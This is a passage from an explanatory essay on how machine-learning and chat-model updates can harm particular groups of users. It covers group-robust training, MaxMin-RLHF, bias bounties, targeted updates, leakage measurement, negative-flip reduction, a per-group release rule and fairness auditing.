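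The choice is harder when the worst-off group gains only slightly. Group DRO would raise everyone else's error rate from 5% to 19.8% to lower the worst group's from 20% to 19.9%, which few people would agree to. Average-loss training has the opposite problem. It would let the worst group's error rate rise from 20% to 90% if a large enough majority gained a fraction of a point. The mixture avoids both extremes, but somebody has to choose m, and how much one group's gain is worth to another can't be determined from the data.

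Whether the extra errors are acceptable may depend partly on their kind. A mistake about a landbird is about as serious as one about a waterbird, so making 38 new mistakes to avoid 3 seems unwise. With the collapsed lungs described earlier, a hospital might reasonably miss many more patients who already have a drain in order to catch a few more who are still untreated. The majority's loss may also matter less if its high score depended on a shortcut such as the background, because some of that score would have disappeared anyway once the pictures changed.

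Neither objective depends on how an earlier version performed. Under group DRO, a group's score can fall from 99% to 92% between versions without affecting the objective, as long as another group is doing worse.

### Protecting groups of raters

The same idea can apply to chat models, with reward in place of loss. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training a model to maximise the reward of whichever group of raters is least satisfied. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on ratings. Their objective is

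the highest possible value of min(r₁, r₂, …, rₖ) − β × (distance from the starting model),

where r is a group's mean reward.

Since ratings rarely come with group labels, the method first finds the groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. At each step of the reinforcement learning that follows, the method finds the group with the lowest mean reward and adjusts the chat model to raise that group's reward.

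To show why one reward model isn't enough, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of raters with different preferences and varied the groups' sizes. With equal groups, a single reward model correctly predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 71.6% for the first group and 42.0% for the second, which is worse than chance. Yet overall accuracy, weighted by group size, rose slightly, from 68.6% to 68.9%.

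The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model, Tulu 2, and had GPT-4 take each group's point of view and compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. They did this for three pairs of groups. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with the larger group first.

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
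| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
| MaxMin | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

A win rate below 50% means the group would have been better off with the old model. With a single reward model and a ratio of 10 to 1, the minority's win rate was below 50% in all three pairs, while the majority gained. MaxMin training helped both groups in every pair, and the majority seems to have done no worse than with the single reward model.

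This is encouraging but weak evidence. Each comparison used 50 prompts, so a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and a 45% win rate could easily be due to chance. But the minority's win rate tended to fall as its share shrank, which makes the pattern more believable. The MaxMin models appear to have been trained on data from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fair comparison is with the top row of the table, where the minority's advantage is between 2 and 8 points. As with last-layer retraining, part of the apparent gain may come from balanced data.

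The groups were also unusually easy to find, because each simulated rater clearly belonged to one of two types and the researchers told the method to look for two. The training data had 60 raters, so a 2% minority would have had about one member among them. *MPO* (2025) adds that MaxMin training can be unstable because it must balance competing goals, and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

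It is also hard to decide which group is worst off. Reward models learn from people's choices between answers, and the choices they predict depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Suppose the mean reward is 1.2 for group A and 0.8 for group B, so the method focuses on improving B's rewards. Adding 1 to every reward in B's model changes none of its predictions, but A now has the lower mean, so the method focuses on A instead. The choice data can't determine which group is actually worse off. Measuring each group's gain over the starting model would remove the arbitrary constant, but we still wouldn't know whether a point of reward means as much to one group as to the other.

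Group-robust preference optimisation applies the group DRO weights to DPO, a method that trains the chat model directly on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Groups with a high loss get more weight. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of such methods, reports that this reduced the difference in loss between the best- and worst-served groups by 34% compared with ordinary DPO, while the average win rate stayed the same. The difference could have shrunk because the worst-served group gained, the best-served one lost, or both.

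Newer work tries to build differing preferences into other training methods. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) modifies GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning. The "group" in GRPO is a batch of answers to one prompt, not a group of people. GRPO rescales the rewards within each batch, and the paper argues that this treats users unequally when their rewards follow different distributions. *TPO* (2026) extends DPO with three levels of protection against changes in the data, and says the method may reduce disparities between groups of users.

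## Can an update be built or checked so that no group loses?

Because only the highest loss counts in group DRO, other groups can still get worse from one version to the next. To rule this out, a developer needs a separate condition for each group:

new loss ≤ old loss.

The old version always meets this condition, so the hard part is improving on it without making any group worse off. A model with a fixed design may be unable to improve for one group without getting worse for another. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) point out in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* that protecting more groups makes this trade-off more severe. They address it by adding a new part to the model for each group that needs one.

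### Patching one group at a time

A bias bounty rewards outsiders for finding groups that a model serves badly, much as software companies pay people who report security flaws. In one version, a participant submits a rule that defines the group and a model that does better for that group. Requiring a better model filters out groups that no model could serve well, such as people in blurry photographs.

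The system handles each submission in four steps:

1. It tests the submitted model on held-out data and multiplies the group's share of the data by the fall in its loss. If the result is large enough, it accepts the submission.
2. It gives everyone in the group the submitted model's answers. Everyone else keeps the answers they had.
3. It checks every group it accepted earlier against all previous versions. If one of those versions served a group clearly better, it points the whole group back to that version.
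4. It repeats the third step until no group needs a repair.

The third step matters because groups overlap. Suppose the system has already accepted a model for women, and someone submits one for people over 60. Half of the over-60s are women, and these older women make up a fifth of all women. The new model cuts the error rate for older men from 35% to 15% but raises it for older women from 15% to 25%.

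| Error rate | Women | People over 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the submission | 12% | 25% |
| After the patch | 14% | 20% |
| After the repair | 12% | 15% |

The repair sends all women back to the previous version. That also helps the over-60s as a whole, because older women were the ones the new model served worse. The process must eventually end, since every patch and every repair lowers the overall loss by at least some minimum amount.

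### What the guarantee covers

For a chosen precision ε, Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that every accepted group satisfies

current loss ≤ lowest loss under any earlier version + ε / (group's share of the population),

with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the developer chooses. The comparison is with the best earlier version, so small losses can't build up over a series of updates.

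However, the allowance is larger for smaller groups. If ε is 0.01, a group with half the population can lose up to 2 percentage points, a group with 5% can lose 20 points, and a group with 1% has no protection at all. Greater precision takes far more data. The proof asks for

65 × ln(2(U + 8/ε³) / δ) / ε³

held-out examples, where U is the maximum number of submissions. With 1,000 submissions, ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, that comes to about 1.3 billion. The formula covers the worst case, and the paper mentions a more complicated method that would need about a tenth as many. Raising the limit to a million submissions would add less than 1%, but halving ε would multiply the requirement by more than eight.

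The guarantee also doesn't cover any group that nobody has submitted. The researchers tested the method on US census data from four states, using 11 groups defined by race, sex or age. In Oregon, where the task was to predict income, the error rate for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders rose after the system accepted models for young and middle-aged people. Nobody had yet submitted Native Americans and Pacific Islanders as a group. The held-out data included only about 110 of them, so part of the rise may be chance.

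After the system accepted a group, that group's error rate on the held-out data never rose, though this often required repairs. The same data determined when a repair was needed, which partly guaranteed the result, so new data would give a fairer test.

A later competition suggests that finding acceptable patches is hard. In *Diversified Ensembling*, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2024) asked 45 teams of students to improve a model that predicts income. The system accepted 20 of the teams' 6,914 submissions. The combined model's error was only about 0.01% lower than that of the best team's own model.

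The method also can't help a group if the records contain few of its members or lack the information that would predict their outcomes. If a group's error rate stays high after many attempts to lower it, the company may need better data on that group. The method also depends on the company wanting to find problems, and *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports concerns that companies have a conflict of interest when they run their own bounties and little incentive to act on the findings.

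Chatbots could use a simpler version of the same idea. If an update helps speakers of most languages but hurts speakers of Swahili, the developer can keep the old model for requests in Swahili. The developer has to recognise the group from the request and pay to run two models. This wouldn't work well for groups that are hard to recognise from their requests, such as people who are becoming delusional.

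### Updating only the part that needs it

A developer can also limit the harm by changing the model for one subgroup without changing anyone else's predictions. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a set of statistical tests for this purpose. SHIFT tests whether any subgroup's results fell sharply when a model moved to a new setting, and then which variables could explain the fall.

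In one study, researchers trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance. In Louisiana, its accuracy fell by 13.7%. SHIFT found a subgroup, about half of the Louisiana records, in which accuracy had fallen by 19.4%. The researchers then compared retraining the model for everyone with an update for this subgroup alone that used only the demographic variables SHIFT picked out. The table shows AUC as a percentage, so guessing scores 50.

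| | Everyone | Affected subgroup | A subgroup that did badly after full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.2 | 59.0 | not reported |
| Full retraining | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Targeted update | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

The targeted update did as well as full retraining in the affected subgroup and appears to have avoided serious harm elsewhere, but the evidence for that harm is weak. The 95% confidence intervals in the last column overlap, running from 24.6 to 59.2 for full retraining and from 46.8 to 83.6 for the targeted update. The researchers also searched for a subgroup in which full retraining did badly, which can exaggerate the difference. They don't give the original model's score in that subgroup. If the subgroup shares no one with the affected one, the targeted model is the same as the original model for those people, so the missing score is also 66.4.

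A targeted update can't hurt anyone outside its subgroup, because their predictions stay the same. But a subgroup that makes up half the population contains many smaller groups, and some of them may do worse.

Sometimes the model doesn't need an update. In a second study, a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital did worse when it was used at a different hospital. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the mismatch, differences in the patient data no longer caused a significant fall in performance in any subgroup.

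### Why language models are harder to patch

Updating a language model for one purpose tends to change its answers to unrelated questions. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured how often this happens. In their procedure, the developer declares before training which requests the update should affect, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The old and new models then answer the same requests. Leakage is the share of answers that change outside the declared area. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

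The tests covered models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and mainly used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. Many of the updates used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. When a LoRA update targeted one field or one policy, only about 7% to 36% of the answers it changed fell within that field or policy.

One of these updates was meant to improve a Qwen model's medical answers. Outside medicine, the model's accuracy rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of its answers switched between right and wrong. So about 4.4% went from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong.

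The remedy that worked was to train the new model to repeat the old model's answers on a broad set of other prompts. This "anchoring" reduced leakage to between a third and a seventh of its previous level for LoRA updates that targeted a field. With a few hundred to a few thousand prompts, Usama and Qadir could then show with high confidence that leakage was below 5%. Anchoring also removed part of a small medical gain in one of their two main models. *Learn Here, Move Less Elsewhere* (2026) describes another way to limit side effects. In tests on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, it reduced the share of changed mathematics answers from 22.4% to 10.2%.

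Low leakage doesn't guarantee that every group is safe, because leakage is an average too. If 2% of the requests outside the declared area come from one group, an update could change the answer to every one of them and still have less than 5% leakage. Similarly, Usama and Qadir found that an edit to a single fact in a model could look well contained on average while changing every answer in one part of the test. A developer would therefore have to measure leakage for each group separately. Leakage also counts improvements, so a high figure is a reason to check a group's answers but doesn't show that the group lost.

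The method also fails for open-ended conversation, because even an unchanged model's replies vary too much for any update to pass. Processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the replies.

### Training that penalises new mistakes

Another way to protect users is to train the new version to avoid negative flips (right answers that become wrong). *MUSCLE* does this for language models that a developer has adapted to a particular task. It starts with the new model, already trained for the task, and trains it a little more. At each token, it checks whether the model being trained currently predicts the right one. If so, training pulls its prediction towards the new model's. If not, training pulls it towards the old model's:

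loss = average over tokens of [m × distance from old model + (1 − m) × distance from new model],

where m is 1 if the current prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Users therefore keep the new model's gains where it does well and get something closer to the familiar behaviour where it fails.

| Task and update | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, *MUSCLE* | Negative flips, ordinary update | Negative flips, *MUSCLE* |
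|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday situations, Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Everyday situations, Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| School mathematics, Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| School mathematics, Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The first row shows the largest reduction in negative flips, about 40%. Some of it comes from higher accuracy, since a model with fewer errors has fewer opportunities for negative flips. If flips had stayed the same share of all errors, they would have fallen from 10.3% to about 7.8%, so higher accuracy could account for roughly 60% of the reduction. In the last row, the old model was right only 3.4% of the time, so it had few correct answers to preserve, and imitating it lowered accuracy.

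*MUSCLE* gives no results for separate groups of users. Its researchers also warn that imitating the old model could carry over that model's biases, which they did not study. If the old model served a group badly, pulling the new model back towards it does not help that group.

A successor for image recognition, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, does report separate results for one relevant set of images. Developers often update an image model to recognise more categories, which can make it worse at the ones it already knew. During training, this method adds a bonus to the score of every new category, so for an image from an old category, the correct score must exceed the new categories' scores by a wider margin. The method removes the bonus after training, which leaves the old categories with some extra margin. It also trains the model to imitate correct answers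 from both the old version and a separately trained new one.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, an ordinary update raised the error rate on the old categories from 33.3% to 40.4%. The new method raised it to only 34.3% and reduced negative flips from 14.0% to 9.3%. The error rate over all categories was 38.6% with the new method and 39.1% with the ordinary update. Since the new method did about 6 points better on the old categories but only half a point better overall, it almost certainly did worse on the new ones. It therefore protects people who rely on the old categories partly to the detriment of those who need the new ones.

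Developers can also cap negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes work by Xie and colleagues that starts from a strict cap on the negative flip rate and then relaxes it into a penalty that ordinary training can handle. But a cap on the overall rate has the same weakness as a cap on leakage. With a 2% cap, a group that asks 2% of the questions could lose every correct answer it used to get. To protect that group, the developer would need a separate cap for it.

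### A rule for releasing an update

Whatever method a developer uses in training, it can still refuse to release an update until every group passes a test. Suppose that the developer decides it can tolerate a loss of at most t points in any group. Both versions answer the same n questions from each group. Write d for the observed change in accuracy, with losses as negative numbers, and f for the share of questions on which the versions disagree. The one-sided 95% lower bound for the true change is approximately

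d − 1.645 × √((f − d²) / n).

The developer releases the update only if this bound is above −t in every group.

With 10% disagreement and no observed change, the bound is −2.6 points for a group with 400 questions and −1.6 points for one with 1,000. If the tolerated loss is 2 points, the release fails the check for the smaller group, even though that group's score hasn't changed.

This rule puts the burden of proof on the update. A rule that blocks a release only after finding a significant loss is easy to pass when a group has few questions, because almost no loss would be significant, whereas this one blocks the update if there are too few questions. It also needs no Bonferroni correction, because if a group has really lost more than t points, that group's own test blocks the update at least 95% of the time, however many other groups there are.

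The rule also blocks many harmless updates. The table applies to an update that leaves every group's true accuracy unchanged, with a tolerated loss of 3 points and 10% disagreement.

| Questions per group | Lower bound if no change is observed | Chance that one group passes | Chance that 20 independent groups all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5.2 points | 24% | close to 0% |
| 400 | −2.6 points | 60% | close to 0% |
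| 1,000 | −1.6 points | 91% | 16% |
| 2,000 | −1.2 points | 99.5% | 91% |

At 80% power, a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing in a given group. With 20 independent groups, the chance that it passes in all of them is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. To have an 80% chance of passing in all 20, it needs a chance of about 99% in each. That raises the number of questions per group from 690 to roughly 1,720, or about 34,000 in total.

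Genuine improvements are more likely to pass. If an update raises every group's accuracy by 2 points, each group tested on 400 questions has a 94% chance of passing. If the groups are independent, all 20 still pass only about 27% of the time. Real groups are rarely independent, so the chance that all of them pass is usually higher than calculated here.

If an update fails for one group, the developer can collect more questions for that group, or release the update to everyone else and keep the old version for that group. Usama and Qadir cite a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that tests an upgrade on separate slices of the data and falls back on the old model. The developer can also choose a larger tolerance for a rare group, but it should do so before seeing the results, so that it can't widen the tolerance until the update passes.

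Two loopholes remain. A developer that keeps submitting new candidates will eventually get a harmful one through. If each of 20 candidates hurts some group by just over the tolerated amount and has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Small losses can also add up. A group that loses 2 points in each of ten releases loses 20 points in total, even if every release meets a 3-point limit. Comparing each candidate with the best earlier version for that group, as the bias-bounty method does, closes this loophole.

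### What an auditor can promise after an update

An outside auditor has a further problem, because the company may replace the model after the audit. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask how many examples an auditor needs to assess the replacement as well. Their main results concern statistical parity, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive decision. If a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the difference is 10 percentage points.

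In this setting, the auditor doesn't know how the current model works but sees a sample of its decisions. The company tells the auditor which kinds of model it may switch to. The easier task is to find one permitted model whose difference between groups matches the current model's as closely as possible, to within an error ε, and the harder task is to find all the permitted models that match.

Ajarra and Basu prove that the easier task is possible exactly when a quantity they call the SP dimension is finite. It measures how many distinct patterns of treatment the permitted models can produce across the two groups. For example, models that separate approvals from refusals with a straight line can label three suitably placed people in eight ways. But if two of the people belong to one group and one to the other, some of those labelings produce the same pattern, so there are only five distinct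 patterns.

The number of examples the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension and to 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. Auditing parity can therefore take fewer examples than learning the model, though according to the paper the difference is no more than a constant factor. If the VC dimension is infinite, neither version of the audit is possible. Real neural networks have a finite VC dimension, but it can be so large that the guarantee requires an impractical number of examples.

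These theorems don't show that an update leaves every group as well off as before. Parity depends only on who gets approved, not on whether the decisions are right. Suppose that half of each group would repay a loan and the old model approves exactly those people. A new model that approves a random half of each group keeps the difference in approval rates at zero but gets half of its decisions wrong. Ajarra and Basu write that their framework extends to prediction error, but to protect groups, an auditor would have to apply it to each group's error.

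### What companies disclose and regulators expect

To apply the release rule, an outsider needs to know how many questions each group had and how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The published results described earlier don't include these counts. Anthropic reports averages or percentages of the English score, while OpenAI does give scores for both GPT-5-thinking and o3 in each language.

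A reader can't tell from two scores how many answers flipped between right and wrong, and so has to treat the scores as separate samples. If both versions score 80% on 400 questions, the lower bound on the change is −4.7 points. If the reader knew that 10% of the answers had flipped, the bound would be −2.6 points. A developer could report the number of flips in each direction for each language with almost no extra work.

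Regulators have begun to accept some updates that a developer has described in advance. According to Usama and Qadir, the EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't require a new assessment when a system changes through learning if its first assessment covered those changes. They also describe a 2024 policy of the US Food and Drug Administration that lets makers of medical devices specify future modifications in a "predetermined change control plan". Both approaches depend on evidence that an update changed only what the developer said it would. Usama and Qadir know of no method before theirs that could supply this evidence for language models.

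An update that changes only what its developer declared can still do worse for some of the groups it affects. A company could announce an update to how its program reads chest X-rays and change nothing else, and the new version could still miss more of the untreated collapsed lungs than the old one did.
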